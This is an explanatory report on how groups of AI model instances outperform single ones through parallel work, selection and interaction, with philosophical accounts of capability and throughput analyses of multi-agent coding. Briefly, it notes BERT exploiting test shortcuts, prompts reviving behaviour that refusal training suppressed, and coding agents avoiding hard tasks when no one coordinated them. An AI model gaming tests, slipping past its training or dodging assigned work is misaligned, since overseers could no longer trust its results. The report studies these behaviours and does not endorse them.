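# Throughput, selection and synergy in collectives of AI model instances

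## Instances, weights and the three routes

A large language model is a program that continues text, and anyone who has it can run as many copies at once as their hardware allows. Developers split a job among the copies, have them all try the same problem and keep the best attempt, or let them read and build on one another's work. Groups arranged in these ways often do better than one copy. The reason depends on the arrangement, and so does the answer to the more philosophical question of whether the group has an ability that the model lacks.

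On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted two papers, 261 pages in all, that prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Whole numbers factor into primes in exactly one way. That rule can fail in quadratic fields, the number systems made by adding a square root such as $\sqrt{-5}$ to the fractions, and a finite group called the class group measures how badly. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. The new proof covers the prime 5 and fields made with the square root of a negative number. It shows that the class groups of these fields contain, on average, exactly 2 elements for which combining five copies of the element gives the identity. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the laboratory credits the discovery to Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents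 on an internal version of the model Gemini 4, working under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes a round of Cogentic's work in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). A coordinator splits the problem into several lines of attack, and independent provers follow them in parallel. One set of reviewers then criticizes each draft separately, while another compares the drafts from the round to find shared blind spots. Both must treat every step as wrong until it is proved. When a draft fails as a whole, the system checks any sound intermediate results again and records them in a permanent ledger, along with the dead ends. The coordinator is not allowed to hold mathematical opinions of its own. The system first found a bound on the average that grew only as a power of a logarithm, then a constant bound, and then the exact value.

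### One set of weights, many instances

The *weights* of a model are the numbers that training has set, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. Every copy has the same ones. Together they define a function whose input is a list of *tokens*, the words and word fragments into which the software cuts a text, and whose output is one score for each token in the vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the usual rule turns scores into probabilities by

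$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the *temperature*, is a setting that the user or developer picks. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list, and applies the function again to the longer list. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand such draws. This is *random sampling*, and it is why two copies of the same weights give different answers to the same question.

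A little randomness is enough to make copies of a model write different texts. Suppose that at some point in a proof the three candidates for the next token have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two copies then draw the same token with probability $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$, and the chance that they agree at twenty such points in a row is below one in a million. Most tokens are far more predictable than this, but a few such points can separate the copies, because each drawn token becomes part of the input for all later ones. A copy that begins "suppose the contrary" goes on to write a proof by contradiction, while another that begins with the case $n=1$ writes an induction. Lowering the temperature $T$ to 0.5 changes the three probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the copies agree more often. If the software always takes the top token, ten copies with the same input produce the same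 text, apart from the effects of small rounding differences in the hardware.

For a given question wording and sampling rule, the weights determine a probability distribution over answers, and each run draws one answer from it. "The model solves this exercise one time in ten" means that correct answers have a total probability of 10% in that distribution.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, consisting of the shared weights, its own text and its own random draws. The text has a maximum length, the *context window*, and the instance can reach anything outside it only through tools or messages. Long tasks can exceed this limit. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), an account of AI agents proving that parts of a data-compression library handle memory safely, reports that an agent typically writes a few hundred proof commands in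 a session before its window is full. A large proof therefore passes through many sessions, each of which leaves a file of notes for the next, and no single proving agent holds all of it. Passing work from one context to another is called a *handoff*, and since notes are shorter than the work they describe, something usually gets lost.

The *scaffold* is everything around the weights that shapes how they are used: the prompt, the rule for drawing a token from the model's scores, the tools, the roles that different instances play and the routes by which messages travel between them. Scaffolds can make a large difference. In *Maestro*, Zhou (2026) describes a system for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The provers report why they failed, and a coordinator that sees the whole proof decides whether to guide a stuck prover, correct a false lemma (an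 intermediate claim) or throw out a bad part of the plan. With the model Claude Opus 5, the system proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems. The same model in its ordinary coding scaffold proved 19, so at least 15 theorems were proved only in Zhou's system. Coordination may not explain the whole gap, because a scaffold that keeps going after a failure can also use more computation.

Several instances, together with whatever splits the work, combines the outputs or carries messages between them, make up a *collective*.

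### Ten copies, three kinds of exercise

In the *aggregative route*, instances do separate pieces of work and the results add up. Suppose instances of one model get each of 100 easy exercises right nine times in ten and take six minutes per exercise. One instance working alone needs ten hours, while ten instances with ten exercises each need one hour. Either way, about ninety answers are right and the total computation is the same. Only the waiting time improves, which may matter a great deal when there is a deadline.

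If all ten instances work independently on the same hard exercise, and each has a 10% chance of solving it, the chance that all ten fail is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. At least one answer is therefore correct with probability 0.65. The user wants one answer, so something has to choose among the ten. This is the *selective route*, and whatever chooses is the *selector*. A *verifier* is a selector that tests answers for correctness, as a proof checker does, and with one the user gets a correct answer 65% of the time. Choosing at random gives a correct answer 10% of the time. Voting can do worse, because if the model gives one particular wrong answer three times in ten, that answer will get about three of the ten votes and the correct answer about one.

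The group raised the chance of success to 65%, using ten times the computation. One instance wrote the whole answer without help, so a user could have had the same 65% chance by running one instance ten times, clearing its context window each time, though this would have taken longer.

The third exercise needs a lemma that is hard to find and easy to use. Suppose the search fills an instance's whole window, leaving no room to finish the exercise. Then no number of instances working independently can solve it. Suppose instead that nine instances search while a tenth waits with an empty window. Each searcher finds the lemma one time in ten, so the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^9$, or about 0.61. A checker confirms the lemma, and the tenth instance receives it in two lines of text. That instance then finishes nine times in ten, so the group has about a 0.55 chance of producing a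 full solution, though no single instance writes all of it. This is the *synergistic route*, in which at least one instance uses another's output and the result beats what instances working independently reach on the same budget.

The finder could also have written the lemma down for itself, cleared its window and carried on, much as the sessions in the liblzma project do. This could be described as one worker with a notebook or as two workers passing a message, since the weights and the text passed between windows are the same in both cases. Whether such a relay counts as synergy depends on what the lone worker is allowed to do in the comparison, and an exact definition of synergy has to specify this.

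Cogentic used all three routes at once. Its parallel provers made many attempts on one theorem, its reviewers selected among them, and its ledger let one prover use a lemma from another's failed draft. Nobody can tell from the finished proof alone which part was responsible for the result. To find out, someone would have to run the same weights with the same amount of computation but without the ledger, and again without the reviewers.

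### Names for the routes

The machine-learning literature often uses "aggregation" for voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), for example, calls a majority vote an aggregator in *PACE*, a method for comparing groups of model instances with single ones. Here, the aggregative route means only adding up separate work, as with the hundred easy exercises, and voting belongs to selection.

PACE also defines a useful unit, the *thread*: a series of model calls in which each call reads only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses it to separate three ways of spending extra computation on a question. "More samples", the selective route, means several one-call threads combined by a fixed rule, such as a vote. "More thinking" means one long thread, which involves no group but is often the strongest alternative to one. "More agents" means that at least one call reads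 the output of another thread. Synergy can occur here, although reading another thread's output doesn't guarantee a gain. The scheme doesn't cover the hundred easy exercises, because it measures accuracy on a given task, and dividing up separate tasks doesn't change accuracy.

In one case, the boundary between routes is a matter of choice. Suppose another instance reads all ten answers to the hard exercise and picks one. PACE classifies this as more agents, because a model call has read other threads' outputs. This report counts it as selection as long as the judge returns one of the ten answers unchanged. If the judge combines parts of them into a new answer, that is interaction, and it may or may not amount to synergy.

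The separation matters because the routes are easy to confuse in results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworks figures that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 pairings of a model with a test. A single run scored 0.670 on average. Five instances scored 0.715 after reading one another's answers and answering again, but a plain vote over their five answers from before the discussion scored 0.747. On these figures, selection alone could provide all of the apparent gain from debate, and the debate itself lost some of what selection would have gained.

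### Whose capability?

When a group of instances succeeds where a single instance fails, it can be unclear whether the capability belongs to the group or was already in the weights. For the easy exercises, hardly anyone would say the group has a new capability. The hard exercise is less clear, because a model that succeeds one time in ten can plainly produce the solution, yet a user who asked once and got nonsense could say with some justification that it can't do the exercise. In the relay with the lemma, no single instance ever produces the whole solution, though every sentence of it comes from the same weights.

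People who write about real results already have to choose what to credit. *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions* (Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić, 2026) announced a proof that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it, a problem from the 1950s. Its disclosure credits the discovery to "an experimental harness on top of Gemini 4 Carbon", with minimal human steering. A harness is a scaffold, so in this wording the scaffolded system found the proof. Reports on Cohen–Lenstra vary more. Radar Digital attributes the papers to Cogentic, while the headline in 新智元 credits an unreleased Gemini 4, meaning the weights. Pagano also has a claim to credit. By that outlet's account, Pagano worked out the core idea by studying the system's finished proof, recast it as a method for every odd prime, and gave that back to the agents. The second paper came out of this, along with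 a better bound for the prime 7 from another DeepMind agent, Aletheia2.

Google DeepMind (2026) described the first Aletheia as a loop in which one part generates a candidate solution, another looks for flaws, and the solution goes back for revision until it passes or the agent reports failure. A single loop of this kind is one thread, so long as each step reads only what came earlier in the loop. Anyone who credits its results to the weights, because the model is only checking its own work, needs a reason not to do the same when several loops share a ledger. Crediting the ledger's results to the group instead requires a reason why a single instance with a notebook isn't already a group of one.

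A nonzero chance of producing a proof is not enough to show that the weights always had the capability in any useful sense. The sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling rule cuts off unlikely tokens, the weights give some positive probability to any text that fits in the window, including a proof of the Cohen–Lenstra case. The same is true of untrained weights, whose scores are noise. A useful account of what the weights can do has to specify how likely success must be and how much help from the scaffold is allowed, and philosophical accounts of ability disagree about this.

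## What it takes to have a capability, and what can have one

On the simplest account of capability, a model can do X if it does X reliably in some setting. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and suspect that most people who build and test models have something like it in mind. They think it is nearly right but add one condition.

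### A conditional account for models

Harding and Sharadin want an account of capability to meet three requirements, one of which is reliability. If Kevin looks at a single vase and correctly calls it a forged Ming, this is weak evidence of an ability to spot forgeries, because Kevin may have guessed. A program that outputs random tokens regardless of its input would also sometimes be right.

An account of capability should also separate competence from performance. Kevin doesn't lose the ability to spot forgeries when somebody dims the lights. Similarly, a model may fail a test with one prompt and pass it with another that contains a few worked examples, although the weights are the same in both runs.

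The remaining requirement is that success not be a coincidence. Suppose Kevin remembers all of these vases and their labels from before, or is really sorting them by how worn they are, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. He then gets every vase right without being able to detect forgeries. Models do this too. Researchers found that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on new examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. The orthodox analysis can handle lucky guesses and bad lighting, but it would count Kevin as able to detect forgeries even if he only remembered the labels.

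To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin adapt the *conditional analysis* of human ability, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore and holds that a person can do X if they would succeed when trying to do it. It is unclear whether a language model ever tries to do anything, so they replace trying with a condition on how the model's output is best explained. A model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, its answers to the questions that test for X reliably succeed when they are best explained as being directed at X. They still use "trying" as shorthand, but they don't claim that a model has a will.

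They propose a test for what an output is directed at. The output passes if it changes when the problem changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user asks a model what 23 + 34 is, and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, it should give a different answer when the tester changes 23 to 24, and answer 57 again when the tester restores the original numbers and asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had first written "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer would still be correct, but it would fail the test because it would stay at 57 when the tester changed 23 to 24. If the user had asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the model might also have answered 57, but a change of wording would probably have produced a different number.

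An output can pass this test and still be wrong. A model that answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34 is adding badly, which counts against its ability to add. If a model replies with a poem, it has not attempted the sum, and Harding and Sharadin would discard the reply before counting successes. They warn that if the tester has to discard nearly everything, the few remaining outputs are poor evidence. When outputs are sampled randomly, the tester also has to compare how often each answer comes up before and after a change.

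The score on a test therefore has several parts:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{try})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{try}) + P(\text{no try})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no try})$$

The last term is coincidence. Capability depends on $P(\text{correct}\mid\text{try})$, under whichever background conditions suit the model best. Suppose a model tries to fulfil 90% of the harmful requests in some test and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, so it fulfils 72% of the requests. Its developers then train it to refuse, and it now tries only 5% of the time. If 80% of its attempts still succeed, it fulfils only 4% of the requests, but its ability has not changed. Harding and Sharadin think training on human feedback mostly works like this, since clever prompts can often bring the old behaviour back. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning, in contrast, makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

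The account runs into trouble if the training works perfectly, so that no prompt can get the model to try. It seems natural to say that such a model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Conditional analyses of human ability have the same problem. Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) discusses a patient in a coma, who can't raise an arm but would raise it if they intended to, because anyone who forms intentions is no longer in a coma. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which is to require that there be something the model is actually likely to do, and that trying to do it would normally lead to X. For a model that outputs text, "likely" can literally mean high probability.

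### Where the model ends

Any claim about what a model can do also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function its weights compute, and treat the sampling rule, the prompt and the rest of the scaffold as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, and suggest choosing one by a rule they call the fixed point perspective. If testers hold some feature of the scaffold constant across all their evaluations of a model, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model. Testers often vary prompts and sampling rules, so these stay outside. When a scaffold chains many model calls together in a complicated way, Harding and Sharadin think it is appropriate to treat it as a change to the architecture, and so as a new model.

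This matters for results like Zhou's, where Claude Opus 5 proved far more theorems inside Maestro than in its ordinary coding scaffold. The weights stay the same and the scaffold varies, so by the fixed point rule the comparison evaluates the weights under two sets of background conditions. Success under one favourable set is enough for a capability, so the capability shown in Maestro belongs to the weights. But if somebody only ever runs Claude inside Maestro and compares this system with other theorem provers, the scaffold is constant across all evaluations. The whole system then counts as a new model, and we attribute the same proofs to it instead.

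So the *bearer* of a capability, the thing that has it, can change with the comparisons that testers make, even if nothing changes inside the computer. This is less strange than it looks if what counts as one model is a matter of convention, as Harding and Sharadin believe, because people want to know different things. Someone about to publish a set of weights needs to know what they can do in the best scaffold that anyone is likely to build around them, while a customer who can only use the finished service needs to know what the service can do.

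Treating the scaffold as background, though, makes it easy to credit the weights with work that the scaffold did. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin's condition excludes this case because the model is copying, so changing the answer in the prompt changes the output even though the problem is the same. The case is harder to judge when the prompt contains a lemma that another instance found. The prompted instance copies the lemma and works out the rest of the proof itself, and the perturbation test doesn't settle whether the whole proof exercises its own ability.

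Sometimes the scaffold removes an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that catches every harmful output before a user sees it. The combined system of model and filter can't produce harmful text. They say the model inside it retains a *generic* ability to do so but lacks a *deployment-specific* one.

### Luck and success

Philosophers draw nearly the same distinction for people, usually between *general* and *specific* abilities. A trained tennis player with no racket or court nearby keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve here and now, because specific abilities depend on current circumstances. Similarly, an instance whose context window is almost full may lack the specific ability to write a long proof that other instances of the same model can write easily.

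According to a popular theory that Jaster calls possibilism, the version of the orthodox analysis that applies to people, someone can do X if they do X in at least one possible situation that matches certain facts. The two kinds of ability differ in which facts we choose. A dancer with a broken leg can't dance if we consider only situations in which the leg is broken, but can dance if we hold only their training fixed.

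The philosopher Anthony Kenny objected that ability doesn't follow the logic of possibility. If $\Diamond p$ means "$p$ is possible", then two laws of that logic are

$$p \rightarrow \Diamond p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond(p \lor q) \rightarrow (\Diamond p \lor \Diamond q).$$

Whatever happens is possible, so if ability were a kind of possibility, anyone who did something would have the ability to do it. But a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's eye once in a lifetime doesn't have the ability to hit it. Ability also breaks a second law of possibility, that if it is possible for one or the other of two things to happen, then at least one of them is possible. Someone facing a shuffled, face-down pack of cards has the ability to pick a card that is red or black, but it doesn't follow that they have the ability to pick a red one or the ability to pick a black one. For the same reason,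 a model that has to guess on true-or-false questions can always give one of the two answers without being able to give the right one.

Jaster accepts Kenny's argument for general abilities but allows a sense of "can" in which people can do whatever they have just done. Jaster also points out that possibilism has trouble with degrees of ability. If one weather forecaster gets 99% of forecasts right and another gets 55%, there is a possible situation in which each is right, so possibilism cannot count the first as more able.

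Jaster's alternative is the *success view*, which makes ability a matter of proportion. Among the relevant possible situations in which an agent intends to do X, the agent has to do X in a large enough share. With $\theta$ for the share required, this comes to

$$\frac{\text{relevant situations in which the agent intends to do X and does it}}{\text{relevant situations in which the agent intends to do X}} \;\ge\; \theta.$$

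How large $\theta$ must be depends on the context. Somebody who drives very badly can truly say "I can drive" when a car needs moving across an empty car park, but not when it needs moving across a crowded city. Likewise, there may be no single correct answer to whether a model can solve an exercise that it solves one time in ten. Reliability is one way of being better at something, and Jaster counts the quality of the performance as another. A pianist who plays a piece beautifully on rare occasions may be a better player than one who gets through it every night.

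For people, it is hard to define a proportion of possible situations, because there are infinitely many of them. Models are easier because their answers to a given prompt already come with probabilities, but somebody still has to decide which prompts are relevant and how much each should count. The idea of measuring ability by proportions is also disputed. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox 2023) questions whether an ability's liability to fail is just the share of tries that fail.

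Jaster's definition in terms of intentions covers only what Jaster calls *agentive* abilities, which are abilities to perform actions. People also have abilities they exercise without intending to, such as digesting food or reading a street sign they happen to pass. For these *non-agentive* abilities, Jaster replaces the intention with a trigger, meaning something to which doing X would be a successful response. Food is the trigger for digestion, so a person can digest if digestion follows in a large enough share of the relevant situations in which there is food to digest. Jaster later conceded in a reply to critics (*Nicht (ganz) agentive Fähigkeiten, unterlassene Handlungen und misslungene Versuche*) that the two labels were badly chosen and that abilities don't divide cleanly into two kinds.

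The trigger version suits language models rather well. A question is a trigger and a correct answer is a success, so we need not establish what the model was trying to do. Memorising answers would presumably not be enough for the capability, because the relevant situations include questions the model has not seen. Harding and Sharadin's perturbation test, which also checks what happens when the question changes, gives much the same result.

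### What several can do together

Both theories can attribute an ability to a single person or a single model, but groups are less straightforward. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) points out that tests on individual drones reveal little about what a swarm can do, and that there is hardly any guidance on when to evaluate the parts of a system and when to evaluate the whole. Some distinctions from the philosophical literature on what people can do together, much of it about moral duties, also apply to groups of models.

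*Joint Abilities* (Albertzart 2025) distinguishes several meanings of "we can do it". If you and I can both crochet, we have a *shared* ability, meaning only that each of us has it. Copies of one model share their general abilities in this way. Amazon's ability to improve its working conditions belongs to a *group agent*. Many philosophers hold that a company can be organised so that it has beliefs and intentions of its own, in which case its abilities belong to one agent made up of people. Two people who can carry a table across a room together have a *joint* ability, without forming a new agent.

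Albertzart argues that people can have a joint ability to do something even when one of them could do it alone. Joint ability is therefore wider than what Albertzart calls *joint necessity*, where an action needs several people either by definition, such as dancing a pas de deux, or because of circumstances, such as lifting a table that is too heavy for one person. Suppose Adam can carry the table alone after a good night's sleep, and Bertrand can after a big breakfast. If joint ability required joint necessity, the two would have it on days when they had slept and eaten badly and lose it on days when they were strong enough to carry the table alone. This is implausible, because they do the same thing together on both kinds of day.

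The point matters for model collectives because synergy, like joint necessity, depends on a comparison with what can happen without cooperation. Two instances might write a proof together that either could have written alone with the same total resources. If instances can have joint abilities at all, this could be one, but it would not be synergy. Albertzart also holds that a high chance of group success does not establish a joint ability. On this view, a large crowd of unskilled dart players has no joint ability to hit the bull's eye, even though someone in it almost certainly will.

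According to the most common view, a joint ability is a property of a plurality, meaning several people taken together. Felix Pinkert, who holds this view, says roughly that agents are jointly able to do something right away if exactly one pattern of their actions stands out as a way of doing it, and each believes that their own part in the pattern is needed. On Anne Schwenkenbecher's looser definition, two agents can do X together if each can do a part, the parts are compatible and together produce X, and the agents could in principle combine them on purpose. Both philosophers also believe in irreducibly joint moral duties. If we together ought to end world poverty, and "ought" implies "can", then the ability to end it must also belong to us together.

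Albertzart objects that an ability is a power that an agent can choose to use, and a plurality has no single will with which to choose. Defenders of the plural view could reply that they ascribe the ability to several agents at once, each with a will. Albertzart thinks they would still have to explain how those agents control the ability. If the agents control it by deciding together, that is already a joint action, which presupposes the kind of ability that needs explaining. Albertzart also objects that definitions based on outcomes are too broad. People sitting in a room raise the carbon dioxide level by breathing, but this is hardly a joint ability.

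In Albertzart's account, joint ability is a relation between agents. For example, Hanno has the ability to dance a pas de deux with Jane, and she has the ability to dance one with him. These abilities rest on others that don't depend on a particular partner, such as Hanno's ability to dance with someone of roughly Jane's height and training. If Jane breaks a leg, Hanno can no longer dance with her, but he keeps this more general ability. Albertzart restricts joint ability to joint action. On most theories, participants in a joint action must share a goal or plan, believe that the others intend to contribute, and respond to the others' intentions.

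On the relational account, all the abilities would belong to the individual instances. Each copy of the same weights in the same role would have the same ability to work with a suitable partner, and starting a second copy would supply the partner. It is doubtful, though, that instances that leave lemmas in a ledger meet the conditions for joint action, since a prover may add a lemma without any information about which instance will use it.

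### Groups that are not agents

In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins argues for a more permissive view, on which a group can have an ability even if it is not an agent and its members have no common plan. Collins defines a group agent as a group committed to becoming rationally unified, with beliefs and preferences that fit together. A mob that storms a parliament has no such commitment, and neither do the buyers and sellers who together settle the price of milk. Yet Collins holds that the mob is able to storm the building and that the buyers and sellers are able to standardise the price.

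Collins offers three reasons for taking this literally. First, the outcome depends on relations between the members' contributions. A mob, for example, has to arrive more or less at once. Second, the group can keep the ability while the individuals change. If one person gives up flying and another starts cutting down trees, humanity can still make the planet uninhabitable. Third, the group's ability gives a more unified explanation of the outcome than a long list of individual abilities would. Collins thinks these reasons together give fairly strong support for the claim that a group has an ability, though none of them proves it.

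Existing definitions are too narrow for such cases. Pinkert requires exactly one pattern to stand out, but there are many ways to storm a building. Schwenkenbecher requires agents to be able to combine their contributions on purpose, but some market outcomes might come about only if nobody is thinking about them. Collins instead proposes that a non-agentive group has the ability to produce an outcome if and only if every member can behave in ways that form part of a pattern across the group that would robustly secure the outcome.

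"Robustly" in this definition means that the outcome would still come about if things went somewhat differently, which excludes flukes and allows for degrees. In early 1989 there was probably a group able to bring down the Berlin Wall, but no group was able to bring it down on 9 November 1989, because too much had to go right for that exact date. The definition also allows a group to include members who contribute nothing. If two journalists can bring down a government with what they know, then so can those two and a third who knows nothing and only has to stay out of the way. Collins accepts that, by the same reasoning, humanity can bring down the government. A collective of model instances would then keep its ability however many idle instances joined it, so the definition alone can't identify which parts of a group matter.

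Albertzart and Collins mostly agree about what such groups bring about but disagree about what to call it. Collins wants the concept of ability to distinguish outcomes of people's intentional behaviour, such as a path that walkers have worn through a forest, from outcomes like a gap where no trees happened to grow. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether anyone was in control. Albertzart wants the concept to fit "ought implies can", for which control matters a great deal, and would say the walkers have a joint *potentiality* to make a path but no joint ability. Collins also thinks obligation requires a capacity for making decisions, and concludes that groups without one have abilities but no obligations.

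Collins still requires the members to be agents, and denies that a volcano has an ability to erupt. Applying the definition to model instances would require either holding that they are agents or finding a version of the definition that doesn't require agents.

### Capability without agency

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as one agent when a simpler causal model, in which a single agent rationally pursues a goal, correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do if somebody interfered with its parts. Their first example is a learning system in which an *actor* chooses actions that a *critic* rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither component aims at the reward itself, but they prove that a model with one reward-maximising agent describes the whole system correctly. They also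 simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When each country used the median vote, the prediction error was 88.6% smaller than that of a baseline that assumed nothing would change. It was 95.0% smaller with a more elaborate mechanism, which economists designed to give citizens an incentive to vote honestly. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's, so treating those countries as agents didn't help. They also prove that, under a technical condition, a group can't form a non-trivial agent if none of its parts adjusts its behaviour to changes elsewhere in the system.

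A thing can have a capability without pursuing a goal, as a pocket calculator can add. People routinely say that the visual system can identify colours or that warm air can hold more moisture, and Harding and Sharadin take such remarks as a reason to think that theories of human ability can help with machines. They leave open whether models are agents. Their condition for having a capability concerns what best explains an output, which a tester can check by changing the question. The triggers in Jaster's account don't involve intentions.

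Philosophers tie ability to agency mainly because many of them are interested in duty and control. Albertzart, for example, sets non-agentive ability aside because the debate about moral duties concerns the agentive kind. Whether a set of weights, or a hundred instances with a ledger, can prove a theorem is a different question. The drawback of dropping agency is that "can" may then apply to almost anything that almost anything might do. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability vs. control*, notes that a theory of ability can cover non-agents if "trying" is removed from the condition, but asks whether the added generality is worth the loss in predictive power. Harding and Sharadin's test and Jaster's notion of a trigger both reduce this problem, because each requires a standard of success for a particular task.

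A system can have either agency or capability without the other. The actor and critic count as one agent that pursues reward even if they are very bad at getting it. The countries with randomly chosen dictators don't behave like agents, but they can still pollute.

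## Many copies working side by side

The hundred easy exercises are a pure case of the aggregative route, because they need nothing from one another and a fixed rule, such as listing the answers in order, is enough to put the outputs together. Each instance gets nine answers right an hour, so the throughput of $N$ instances, in correct answers per hour, is

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N = 9N.$$

The throughput of many copies working side by side is rarely just the sum of what each could do alone, and the differences account for most of the problems people have when they run many instances on a real job.

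### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

The philosopher of biology Wimsatt, in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), gives four conditions that a property of a whole has to meet to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties:

- **Swapping parts.** The property stays the same when parts trade places, or when equivalent parts replace some of them.
- **Adding or removing parts.** The property changes only in amount.
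- **Regrouping parts.** It makes no difference whether we combine the parts directly or first combine them into subgroups.
- **No cooperation or inhibition.** The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

A property that fails any of these conditions is emergent in Wimsatt's sense, meaning only that it depends on how the parts are organised. Mass meets all four conditions however we divide an object. Volume doesn't, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately. The oxygen-carrying capacity of blood also fails, because the four subunits of haemoglobin take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than separately.

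The rule for combining the parts need not be addition. If a signal passes through amplifiers that multiply its strength by 2, 3 and 5, the total gain is 30 in any order, but only if the amplifiers are ideal and connected in a single line. Real amplifiers distort signals that are too strong or too weak, so their order matters. Wimsatt thinks most apparent aggregates also depend on such conditions, and look simple because people forget which ones they have held fixed.

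Swapping one instance for another changes throughput on the easy exercises little, because instances with the same weights and prompt are more interchangeable than the workers in any human workforce. They become less interchangeable as they work, since an instance that has spent two hours reading one part of a program is better placed to change that part than a fresh one.

Each added instance contributes nine correct answers an hour until every exercise has been assigned. With 100 exercises, a 101st instance has nothing to do, and no number of instances can finish in less than the six minutes that one exercise takes. Splitting ten instances into two teams of five doesn't change their total output unless it changes the work they do, for example because each team needs its own coordinator.

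The condition on cooperation and inhibition holds for the exercises because no instance can see or change another's work. It fails as soon as the instances share something, such as a file that two of them try to edit.

Wimsatt's conditions don't separate the aggregative route from the selective one. Wimsatt allows "or" as a rule for combining parts, and with a perfect verifier, ten attempts at a hard exercise succeed if attempt 1 is correct, or attempt 2 is correct, and so on. This rule meets all four conditions. The routes differ because ten correct answers to the same exercise are worth no more to the user than one.

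### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand times as fast

Most real jobs contain some work that can't be shared out. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits parallel machines, and the same arithmetic applies to model instances. Suppose one instance takes one unit of time to do a whole job, and a share $s$ of that time goes on *serial* work, which only one instance at a time can do. The others can divide up the remaining $1-s$ but have to wait for the serial part, so $N$ instances need $s + (1-s)/N$. The speed-up is therefore

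$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}.$$

With 5% serial work and 1,000 instances, the speed-up is $1/(0.05 + 0.00095)$, or about 20. Even with unlimited instances, the serial work would still take 5% of the original time, so the speed-up cannot exceed 20.

| Serial share $s$ | 10 instances | 100 instances | 1,000 instances | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
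| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Waiting costs less with model instances than with people. A waiting instance produces no tokens, so a customer who pays by the token pays almost nothing for the delay.

Splitting a job adds to $s$, because somebody has to decide on the pieces before anyone can start on them. Merging the results and testing the finished whole also add to $s$. A person in the loop can be the largest serial part. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) reports that two or three coding agents were about the most one person could sensibly run by hand. Its author now uses Grimm, a tool built at an investment fund, which runs anywhere from two to more than a hundred instances of Claude on one machine and lets the user talk to them through a web page.

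The best evidence on how large $s$ can get comes from *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, an engineer at the programming-tool company Cursor. Agents of equal rank coordinated through one shared file, which each agent had to lock before claiming a task so that no two would claim the same one. Twenty agents slowed to the effective throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Solving Amdahl's formula for $s$ gives a serial share between 30% and 47%. That figure reflects the locking system more than the job, since some agents held locks too long or failed to release them.

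Lin then replaced the locks with a rule that let agents read the file freely but rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Dividing the agents into planners and workers succeeded. Planners created tasks, and each worker finished one task without coordinating with other workers. Cursor also tried an agent that integrated everybody's changes, but dropped it because it held up more work than it helped. After these changes, hundreds of workers could run at once on the same code. They wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in about a week, though Lin concedes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) that the result fell far short of polished software.

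Amdahl's formula is too kind in one respect, because it treats the serial share as fixed. When instances edit the same material, every new one can also conflict with those already there. Suppose each instance adds a small cost $c$ to everyone's merging, so that the time becomes

$$T_N = s + \frac{1-s}{N} + cN.$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $c = 0.0001$, the speed-up peaks at about 14 with about 97 instances and falls to 6.6 with a thousand, so past some size, more copies make the job slower. Conflicts can also be concentrated in a few places. According to the software firm Hyrax (2026), Cursor found one file that 1,173 agents had touched, with 7,771 conflicts.

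Better coordination can move the point at which this happens. In July 2026 Lin had an old and a new version of Cursor's system rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and time limit. Running Grok 4.5, the new version passed 80% of a hidden set of tests after four hours. The old one got so tangled that Cursor paused it before its second hour was over. Lin suspects that the gain came less from parallel work than from limiting each agent's context to its own piece of the task. If so, the comparison is stronger evidence about what fits in one context than about throughput.

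### Doing the same thing twice

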